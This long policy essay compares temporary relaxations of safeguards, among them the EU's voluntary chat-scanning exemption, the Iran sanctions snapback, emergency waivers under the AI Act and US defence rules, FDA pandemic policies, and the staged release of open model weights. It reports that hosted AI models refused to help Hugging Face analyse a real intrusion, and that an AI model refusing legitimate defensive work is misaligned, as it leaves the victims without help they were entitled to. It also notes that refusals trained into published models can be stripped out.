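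Even so, the Parliament gained much less from the lapse than it had asked for when it voted 458 to 103. The next deadline may not go better. The Commission must report on the exemption within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, about nine weeks before it expires. Last time, the Commission proposed an extension 15 weeks before expiry and there was no time to negotiate, so it will probably have to make any proposal for 2028 before the evidence is available.

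Supporters dislike this cycle too. The IWF, a British charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, complains that the temporary law leaves child protection dependent on repeated political decisions. According to Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), the Council wants the long-term law to make voluntary scanning permanent. That would end both the uncertainty and the opponents' regular chance to bargain.

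### Raising the bar at each renewal

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a rising threshold for renewing emergency powers after a terrorist attack, such as detention without the usual evidence. The executive could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then approve the emergency for about two months by a simple majority, but the next two months would need 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%. If a vote fell short, the powers would end. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority of the National Assembly and each later one needs 60%.

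The comparison is loose because the EU exemption lasted for years. If the 2021 law counts as the first approval and the 2024 extension as the second, the 2026 vote would have needed 70%. The table applies that threshold to the Parliament's four votes, excluding abstentions.

| Vote in 2026 | For the exemption | Against | Share in favour | Reaches 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March: narrow version, to August 2027 | 458 | 103 | 82% | Yes |
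| 26 March: Commission's extension | 228 | 311 | 42% | No |
| 9 July: Council's text | 276 | 314 | 47% | No |
| 9 July: text without encrypted messages | 286 | 276 | 51% | No |

Only the narrow version would have passed. Ackerman's design is meant to make supporters of a power that keeps getting renewed trim it until nearly everyone can accept it. The governments would also have had a stronger reason to take the narrow version in March, because they could not have hoped to get the broad one through in July. But if the 70% applied to all sitting members, 458 votes would have come to about 64%, and the narrow version would have failed too.

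The main objection is that a minority can end a power that most legislators believe is saving lives. The US House renewed the Section 702 surveillance programme in 2024 with 65% of the vote. Under Ackerman's rule, this third long renewal would have needed 80%, so 21% of members could have ended the programme or demanded something unrelated in exchange for their votes. Ackerman accepts this drawback because he thinks emergencies tend to become normal. How far one agrees with him depends on whether one fears losing a necessary power more than never getting rid of an unnecessary one.

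The rising threshold also does little at the start, when legislators are most frightened. The House passed the PATRIOT Act in October 2001 by 357 votes to 66, a large enough majority to meet even the 80% step.

Governments could also get round Ackerman's rule. They could let a measure lapse and pass a new one, which would reset the required vote to a simple majority. The EU's July 2026 law is formally a new regulation because the old one had expired, so a lawyer could argue that it was a first approval. Governments could instead make the power permanent by an ordinary vote. The rule would need to be in a constitution, with a court to decide when a "new" emergency is the old one again.

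### Letting inaction restore the restriction

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and lifted its earlier sanctions. In this case, the sanctions are the restriction and lifting them is the relaxation. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back, so the resolution included a procedure known as snapback.

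Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a participating country could notify the UN Security Council that Iran was significantly failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Britain, France or the United States could block it alone.

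Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China tried to delay the sanctions' return by six months and got the same four votes. The sanctions on Iran came back on 28 September. Nine votes would have been just enough to impose new sanctions in the ordinary way, but Russia and China could have vetoed them. Under snapback, the countries that wanted the sanctions back could instead veto a continuation of the relief.

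The three governments used the snapback power seven weeks before it was due to expire on 18 October 2025. After that date, the old sanctions would have ended permanently.

The EU exemption could have included a similar clause. A complaint from a data-protection authority would have set a deadline, after which scanning would have had to stop unless the Parliament voted to continue it. If members had voted as they did on the Council's text in July, the exemption would have ended by 314 votes to 276, and absences would not have affected the result.

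By September 2025, when the snapback took effect, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the crisis gave Western governments more reason to restore sanctions on Iran. In a war or a race over AI, governments would usually be under pressure to keep safeguards relaxed, and the few people entitled to start the countdown to restoring them might decide not to.

Letting one party trigger the return of restrictions can also lead to disputes about who has that right. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use the snapback in 2020. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected that it was no longer a participant, and most countries ignored its announcement that the sanctions were back. In 2025 Russia and China again rejected the procedure as invalid. Sanctions work only if other countries apply them. The default could restore the legal text without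 those countries' cooperation, but it could not make them enforce it.

People who rely on a relaxation also have reason to object to a snapback. A company that signed a long contract with Iran could lose its business because one government complained, and under an AI snapback a hospital could lose a tool it depended on. The resolution spared contracts signed before the sanctions returned, if they complied with the deal. That is fairer to the companies, but it makes the restored restriction incomplete.

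The returning sanctions also did not undo what Iran had done in the meantime. The deal had capped its uranium enrichment at 3.67%, but the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is much closer to weapons grade.

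## Emergency waivers that are reviewed afterwards

Legislatures had months to debate the surveillance trials and privacy exemptions described so far, but police looking for a kidnapped child may have only hours. For such emergencies, rule-makers often provide a waiver that lets an official skip a safeguard immediately and account for the decision later. A judge or regulator may review the decision, or the permission may expire or be withdrawn.

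The EU's AI Act contains a strict version of this kind of waiver and a looser one. The American versions vary more, and the waiver for autonomous weapons requires no later review.

### Starting the cameras before asking

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which usually means software that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The ban has exceptions for finding abducted, trafficked or missing people, for preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for locating suspects in serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get authorisation for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority.

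In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They must also notify the national data-protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act in that country, of every use. Both authorities send yearly reports to the European Commission.

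The authority is independent of the police and its decision binds them, but the 24-hour limit covers only the request. The Act sets no deadline for the answer, so the use can continue until the authority decides, unless national law adds a cut-off. FISA, the American law that contains Section 702, sets a cut-off for wiretaps. The attorney general can approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before a court does, but the surveillance must end after seven days if the court still hasn't approved it.

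Suppose police start scanning a railway station on a Friday evening to find a man they believe is planning an attack. They arrest him two hours later, send their request on Saturday, and receive a refusal on Monday. The scanning has already ended, so the refusal cannot stop it. Deleting the match does not release the man, but the police need other grounds to hold him because the Act bars any decision with adverse legal effects that rests solely on the software's output. The refusal would achieve much more if the police had not found him and were still scanning on Monday.

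Deletion protects the people whose faces the software scanned, but it also removes the best evidence of what the police did. Someone the software wrongly flagged may need that evidence to complain. The notices to the two regulators remain, but they leave out sensitive operational details.

These rules on live identification have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, says the new bans start on 2 December 2026.

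The omnibus did postpone a related safeguard for recorded footage. Article 26 of the Act requires police to seek authorisation within 48 hours when they use biometric software to search recordings for a particular suspect, unless they are first identifying someone from facts tied to the offence. This duty is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which the omnibus deferred for uses including law enforcement, according to National Law Review. Until December 2027, police need authorisation to search a station's recordings only if another law requires it, although the AI Act already requires it for scanning the station live.

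### Using a system before its assessment

Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 46 allows an exception. During a flood, for example, a national regulator could permit the use of software that ranks emergency calls even if its provider had not finished the assessment.

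The regulator needs exceptional reasons, which may concern public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 46*, the permission lasts for "a limited period" while the assessment continues. The provider must finish the assessment without undue delay, but the article sets no number of days. The regulator may grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so the provider skips the formal proof but must still meet the requirements. However, a regulator in a hurry will have less evidence for that conclusion.

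The regulator must tell the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If nobody objects, the permission counts as justified under the Act. If somebody does, the Commission consults the country and decides whether the permission is justified, and the regulator must withdraw it if not. Inaction therefore keeps the relaxation in place, unlike under the Iran snapback, where it restored the sanctions.

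In an urgent case, police and civil-protection authorities can start using a system before getting permission. The European Commission's *Recital 130*, from the Act's introductory text, justifies this on the grounds that rapid access to new technology may be crucial for health and safety. The authorities must request permission during or after the use, without undue delay, and if the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Unlike Article 5, Article 46 sets no 24-hour limit for the request.

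It is unclear whether Article 46 applies in practice today. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the omnibus delayed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 46 is in section 5, as Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems* shows, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But section 1 defines which systems are high-risk and section 2 sets their requirements, and neither applies to stand-alone systems until 2 December 2027.

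The emergency exception has thus taken effect 16 months before the rule it is an exception to. Until that rule applies, a ministry in a crisis can deploy such a system without an assessment, a request to a regulator or notice to the Commission, because the Act does not yet require an assessment.

### The American waivers

The US government has several waivers for AI safeguards, and they differ most in what happens after an official grants one.

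| Safeguard | Who grants the waiver | How long it lasts | Who must hear of it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review of autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09) | Deputy Secretary of Defense | No limit | Congress's defence committees, within 30 days | Nothing specified |
| Minimum practices for high-impact AI (OMB memorandum M-25-21) | The agency's chief AI officer | No fixed limit, but a yearly reassessment | The Office of Management and Budget, with a public summary | Revocation by the chief AI officer |
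| Pentagon requirements that are not in statute (January 2026 AI strategy) | A barrier-removal board | No limit in the strategy | Nobody outside the Pentagon | Nothing specified |
| Ban on certain AI contractors (presidential memorandum NSPM-11) | Agencies, through a process their heads set up | At most one year | Two White House advisers, within 30 days | Expiry |

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before troops receive them. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Some weapons need no senior review, such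 as operator-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.

Any of the four officials who take part in these reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's separate rules on testing still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts it among the directive's significant loopholes. The larger weakness is that the directive doesn't require anyone to carry out the skipped review when the urgency passes, so a weapon that entered service during a war could stay in service afterwards. The closest thing to a later check is that a modified version of the weapon may need its own senior review or another waiver.

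Congress added a reporting requirement in Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. The committees can question a waiver that outlasts its expected duration, but they have no vote on it, and it does not lapse when that period ends.

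The waiver's record is hard to judge because there is no public record of its use. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected that the 90-day deadline raised doubts about whether the Pentagon had analysed the risks to its own troops, including friendly fire. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's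 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by late October. The 2023 waiver therefore probably still stands, and the duty to notify Congress extends to any successor directive.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees civilian agencies, sets their main rules. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires minimum practices for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably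 impede critical operations.

This is a better design than the Pentagon's, because officials must reopen the question every year and the public can see that a waiver exists. But the chief AI officer grants, reassesses and can revoke the waiver, and M-25-21 also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency. M-25-21 was still the reference point in mid-2026. NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for national security systems, which the OMB memorandum does not cover, and required that policy to be as consistent with M-25-21 as possible.

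The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with its own rules. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibited uses of AI. For instance, the department still forbids staff to rely solely on AI output for an arrest or a denial of benefits, but the officer can now waive that ban. The officer must consult colleagues and document the reasons, and cannot override law, regulation or government-wide policy. M-25-21 still limits the officer where it applies, but the department can lift a ban that exists only in its own directive.

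The Pentagon's barrier-removal power is the broadest of the four in the table. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda of 9 January 2026 that set a "wartime-speed" agenda for military AI (the administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War). One of them, the AI strategy, let a board waive non-statutory requirements so that internal rules would not slow the use of new systems. Non-statutory rules are often safeguards, and Directive 3000.09 is one example.

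If the board waived the senior review of a weapon, Congress might not hear of it. The reporting duty covers waivers "under" the directive, and a lawyer could argue that the board had acted under the strategy instead. There is no public sign that the board has tried this. Congress could resolve the question by putting more safeguards into statute, where the board cannot waive them. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions on autonomous weapons that stress human judgment, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, though the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

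### A relaxation that ended

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that diagnoses or treats patients. Many devices need FDA clearance before sale, which manufacturers usually get by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 emergency, the FDA relaxed this requirement for several kinds of product.

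One policy let manufacturers make limited changes to cleared scanners and image-analysis software, some of which uses AI, without a new clearance. Another covered digital treatments for psychiatric conditions such as depression and insomnia, so that patients could get help without visiting a clinic. Both policies applied only if the product did not create an undue risk. The FDA used enforcement discretion, announcing that it did not intend to object rather than formally waiving any law.

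The policies were to last as long as the public health emergency. The health secretary kept renewing it, usually for 90 days at a time, until it ended on 11 May 2023. Six weeks before the emergency ended, the FDA published a three-step transition plan. From 11 May, manufacturers had to report injuries and malfunctions as usual. From 9 August, they also had to register their products and report recalls. On 7 November the policies ended, and anyone still selling an uncleared product needed to have applied for clearance. A firm whose application the FDA had accepted by then could keep selling while it waited for a decision.

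Akili, a company that makes video games as treatments for attention disorders, used this route. In June 2023 it released a game for adults with ADHD under the psychiatric policy, without clearance. It kept selling the game during the FDA's review and received clearance a year later. The case also shows a weakness in the route, because the emergency had already ended when the game came out and Akili was using a pandemic exception to enter the market early.

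The safeguard came back partly because the clearance requirement had stayed in law throughout, so the FDA could restore it by withdrawing a statement about enforcement, without a vote in Congress. Companies also had less reason to fight the November deadline because they had six months to prepare and could stay in business while they complied. The plan generally let products already in use remain with accurate labelling, so hospitals did not have to throw out equipment immediately. This made the safeguard's return easier to accept but also incomplete.

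Some of the waivers nearly became permanent. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the health department proposed permanently exempting more than 80 types of device from clearance, including several kinds of software that analyse medical images. Its main evidence was that the FDA had received few or no reports of harm from them. That is weak evidence for image software, since a doctor who misses a tumour because a program missed it may never know to report it. The Biden administration withdrew the proposal in April 2021. The 2023 restoration therefore depended on an election as well as on a good transition plan.

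In October 2023 the FDA also issued a lasting policy that allows limited changes to certain devices for monitoring patients remotely, another area it had relaxed in 2020. This is a reasonable use of a temporary relaxation, because the agency decided separately which parts to keep and let the rest end.

The FDA case, though, is a weak test of whether waivers can be withdrawn under renewed crisis pressure. The policies lasted three and a half years, through every wave of the pandemic, and the agency withdrew them only when the emergency was over. By November 2023, hospitals were not short of scanners. If a new virus had arrived that October, the FDA would probably have kept the policies, and that decision would have been hard to fault.

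### Can a later reviewer still refuse?

Critics of these waivers object that a review after the fact mostly approves what officials have already done. By then, refusing means telling the police that they broke the rules during an attack, or telling an army to hand back a weapon it has learned to depend on. Refusing is also riskier for the reviewer, who takes the blame if something then goes wrong but rarely hears again about a waiver they approved.

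The objection is strongest when the use is over within hours, as in the railway station example. A later refusal cannot undo that search, although it may make the police more careful next time. When the use continues, a reviewer can still stop it, but each month of delay makes that harder because soldiers train with the weapon and the manufacturer takes new orders. The delay matters less under Article 5, where the request is due within a day, than under Directive 3000.09, where no review is due.

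Defenders reply that people in an emergency would ignore a slow review beforehand. A police chief whose officers could find a kidnapped child by switching on the software would probably do it whatever the law required, and without a legal exception nobody would report it. The Pentagon's experience gives this view some support. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, describes a senior review so demanding that no military organisation had tried it. But this is better evidence that people avoid a demanding review than that they ignore one, because it happened over years of ordinary weapons development, not in a crisis. It may also only mean that the review discouraged weapons its designers wanted to discourage.

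Prior review can also be made faster, as the Pentagon did in 2026 for defences against drones, according to a press release reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days, and officials can give interim or time-limited approvals when tests show a low or manageable risk. If an official has not decided within 30 days, the applicant notifies the Secretary's office. Faster review avoids much of the delay that people use to justify waivers. This process also favours approval, because an official who refuses must send written reasons to a task force, and the release mentions no such duty for one who approves.

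The Pentagon is short of people to carry out reviews. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the division that promotes responsible AI across the department. The division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The GAO also surveyed officials on 10 military AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey is small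 and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, a later review of a waived weapon would need monitoring data, and these officials did not know whether anyone would collect it.

The Pentagon could address much of the objection by letting a waiver of the senior review expire after a set period unless the officials who skipped the review had completed it by then. Troops would get the weapon on the first day, and its supporters would have to make their case while the evidence from its use was fresh. The White House has already accepted a time limit in a related case. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and caps any exception at one year, even when national security requires the company's services. The memorandum also ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, and that update could apply the same limit to weapons that skip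 their review.

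## Releasing model weights in stages, or not at all

The FDA could end its pandemic exceptions because manufacturers still needed its clearance to sell their products. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no comparable control over the people who download them. This makes publication the least reversible way to relax an AI safeguard, so a developer that might want to restore the safeguard has to do most of its thinking before publishing.

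### A model its publisher tried to withdraw

The AI company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that a public dataset used to train the model included links to suspected child abuse images. The researchers recommended that sites stop distributing versions without safeguards where feasible. In August 2024, Runway deleted the model's page on Hugging Face without giving a public reason.

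After Runway deleted the model, other users soon uploaded copies, so it stayed easy to find. The deletion mostly inconvenienced people with ordinary uses, whose programs fetched the file from Runway's address and stopped working until somebody changed the address. Anyone who had saved the file could keep using it.

A developer's later fixes may not reach these copies either. Tse and colleagues point out that people have to choose to install the fixes, and some who built products on the model two years ago no longer maintain them. Altered versions spread easily. Altering the largest models takes a lot of computing power, but once one well-equipped team has removed the trained refusals and published the result, people with far less skill can download it.

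Safeguards best survive the publication of a model's weights when the developer builds them in before training. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on data without hazardous material resist later tampering far better than models corrected after training, and do as well on unrelated tasks. A user can still give such a model the missing information in a document. Leaving out material also suits research on dangerous pathogens better than information about security holes, because a model that can't recognise a security hole can't help anyone fix one.

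### Gates before publication

Staged release widens access in steps, with a check, or gate, before each one. The developer looks at what happened in the last step and decides whether to continue. This is a typical sequence for a model that ends up open:

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can observe | How it can go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | Staff and invited auditors | What the model can do, with its safeguards and without them | Cancel the next stage |
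| Selected partners | Vetted researchers or security firms, in a controlled setting | What skilled users achieve, and where safeguards block legitimate work | End the partners' access |
| Hosted access | Customers, through an app or API | Real requests, including attempts at misuse | Narrow or close the service |
| Published weights | Anyone | Indirect signs, such as altered copies that people post publicly | It can't recall copies |

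A mistake at one of the first three stages loses the developer time or customers, but a mistake at the last, publishing the weights, is permanent. The earlier stages may be a poor guide to the last, because hosted customers use the model with its safeguards on and know the provider is watching. Tse and colleagues therefore want testers to try to strip the safeguards before publication and measure what a well-resourced group could then do. They also set a lower danger threshold for models a developer plans to publish.

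Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says developers should write down in advance which attackers they have in mind, including their skills, money and time. A model that doesn't help a lone amateur in a test may still help a funded team. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Failing a pre-release test can therefore be a good reason to stop a release, but a model that passes may still be dangerous.

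The best-known staged release is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. When OpenAI announced the model in February, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). In the meantime, OpenAI watched for misuse and found no strong evidence of it, while university partners studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. But in August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size, so for about the last ten weeks OpenAI was withholding something that people could get elsewhere.

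Recent stages are much shorter. The Chinese developer Moonshot opened hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. In August Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find security flaws, over two weeks. It gave selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI conceded that it could not control how people used or modified the model after release. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

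A two-week delay may be long enough to learn something about a model, but it leaves very little time to protect anyone. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Maintainers would have to write and test the fixes, and users would have to install them. Tse and colleagues, whose co-authors include three people from Z.AI, present the release as an example of good practice and say that the company published the weights only after completing its evaluations. But Z.AI had announced the length of the delay at the start, so the release seems to have depended more on a set date than on the evaluations. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the release with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

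Tse and colleagues propose that developers publish low-risk models outright and suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line, such as a serious cyber-attack capability. Developers would release models in between in stages, only to approved users, or through an API while evaluating whether to publish them. *Beyond the Binary* likewise argues that demonstrated safety should determine how open a model is. It also notes a weakness in leaving this decision to each company, since one can publish a model that another considers too dangerous.

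Governments have not filled this gap. Zhang says official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise restrictions on publishing weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but no clear procedure exists for imposing them. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the framework reportedly does not yet cover open models, which developers cannot withdraw.

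### When a substitute appears

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but withholding them protects the public only until someone else publishes a model with similar capabilities. Several groups have tried to measure how long that takes.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used an index combining many benchmarks to estimate that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put the gap on cyber-security at four to seven months. Internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had shown a gap of six to ten months.

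AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.AI's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. At advertised prices, a long attack run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it resembled.

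Other evidence suggests a longer gap. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber-security when it was released, but significantly behind the strongest American closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

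How the newer GLM-5.3 compares with closed models depends heavily on the test. Z.AI reported that it beat two leading American models on a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber-security. That is roughly the frontier's level in January or February 2026. In April, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI had warned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

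Suppose a developer lets 50 security teams use a new model for six months before it decides on wider access. In month four, another company publishes the weights of a model with a similar ability to find security holes. Anyone the first developer excluded can now download the rival model or use it through a hosting company. The restriction therefore has little effect in its last two months. It still keeps outsiders from using any abilities the rival model lacks, and the first developer can still withdraw its own model. But most attackers who wanted the capability now have it, and so do the defenders outside the 50 teams.

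If the gap had been seven months, the six-month stage would have ended before the rival arrived and lost nothing. A developer can't know when it announces a stage whether a rival will arrive before the stage ends. Limiting access may lengthen the gap, because rivals sometimes train on the answers of models they can query, and a model with 50 customers gives them less to copy. Still, it makes more sense to tie the stage to events than to a date. Commey would reopen a release decision when new foreign weights appeared, when the cost of running models fell sharply, when people removed a model's safeguards, or when defenders failed to install promised protections. Under that approach, the developer in the example would review its restriction in month four. It might then admit every hospital but still keep the weights private.

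### A model of who waits

A restriction delays some people more than others. An intelligence agency can steal weights or wait for a foreign release, while a small software project may lack both the money and the skills to find a substitute. Commey's paper models this mathematically with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect software.

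Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute, so a group with a rate of λ a year waits 1/λ years on average. He sets the adversaries' rate at 0.95 and the defenders' at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Under these assumptions, a restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever the adversaries' rate is higher.

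The probability that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). After one year, Commey's rates give a probability of about 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing it helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. But opportunistic attackers, who would barely have looked for a substitute, gain almost the full benefit of publication.

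A developer can try to help defenders first by giving selected teams the model and publishing it later. That creates a real head start only if the teams install protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If teams install protections at rate μ and the private period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline has μ = 2.5, so a team needs almost five months on average. With that figure, a two-week period succeeds only about 9% of the time and a six-month one about 60%. No period, however long, does better than 72%, because some adversaries find a substitute first. The rates are illustrative, so 9% is not an estimate for GLM-5.3, but the calculation shows why the defenders' speed matters as much as the length of the delay.

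Commey then scores four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, with later years counting for less. He does this once with his baseline figures and again for each of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Higher scores are better, and the units are arbitrary.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or approved access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
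| Defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Hosted or approved access was best in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. That policy does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. The low score for open weights with few restrictions reflects his assumption that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse even though skilled users can remove them. If that assumption is roughly right, developers should include refusals in published models, knowing that some people will strip them out.

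Two of the assumptions matter a great deal for temporary restrictions. Commey assigns irreversibility a fixed penalty, so the model cannot show how bad an unrecallable release is. A reader who thinks the penalty is too low can raise it and may find that a different option ranks first. The model also treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, but a rival's publication gives every group a substitute on the same day, as in the six-month example. Commey acknowledges both limits and says that nobody has yet measured the quantities a real decision would need, such as how long defenders take to turn access into installed protection.

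### The case for publishing

The strongest recent example in favour of openness comes from Hugging Face itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the company's systems during an internal cyber-security test. Its staff wanted AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. According to Commey, commercial hosted models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This also kept sensitive evidence inside the company.

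The safeguards thus blocked a victim during an emergency, and the victim used an open model instead. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused, and nobody compared the models under matched conditions, so it is hard to say how often this would happen. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

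Openness also limits the power of a few companies to decide who may use advanced AI. Commey notes that restricting a model protects a developer's subscription revenue and its hold over users whether or not it makes anyone safer. This is a good reason to ask for evidence when a company claims that safety requires keeping a model closed. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish model weights, such as undercutting a competitor, while other people are harmed by misuse.

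Supporters of openness say that the burden of proof should lie with whoever wants a restriction. In one version of this argument, Tse and colleagues say that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available. But every developer can use the same argument, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a series of small steps can add up to a large increase in risk. The question is harder to settle because tests cannot prove a model safe. A developer that must prove safety may never publish a capable model, but if critics must prove danger instead, the proof may arrive after the weights have spread.

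It seems reasonable to shift the burden of proof to the developer once a comparable open model exists. Before then, a short delay does fairly little harm and leaves publication possible later, so modest evidence of danger should be enough to justify it. Afterward, the developer should have to show what its restriction still prevents, because it may be excluding defenders without stopping attackers.

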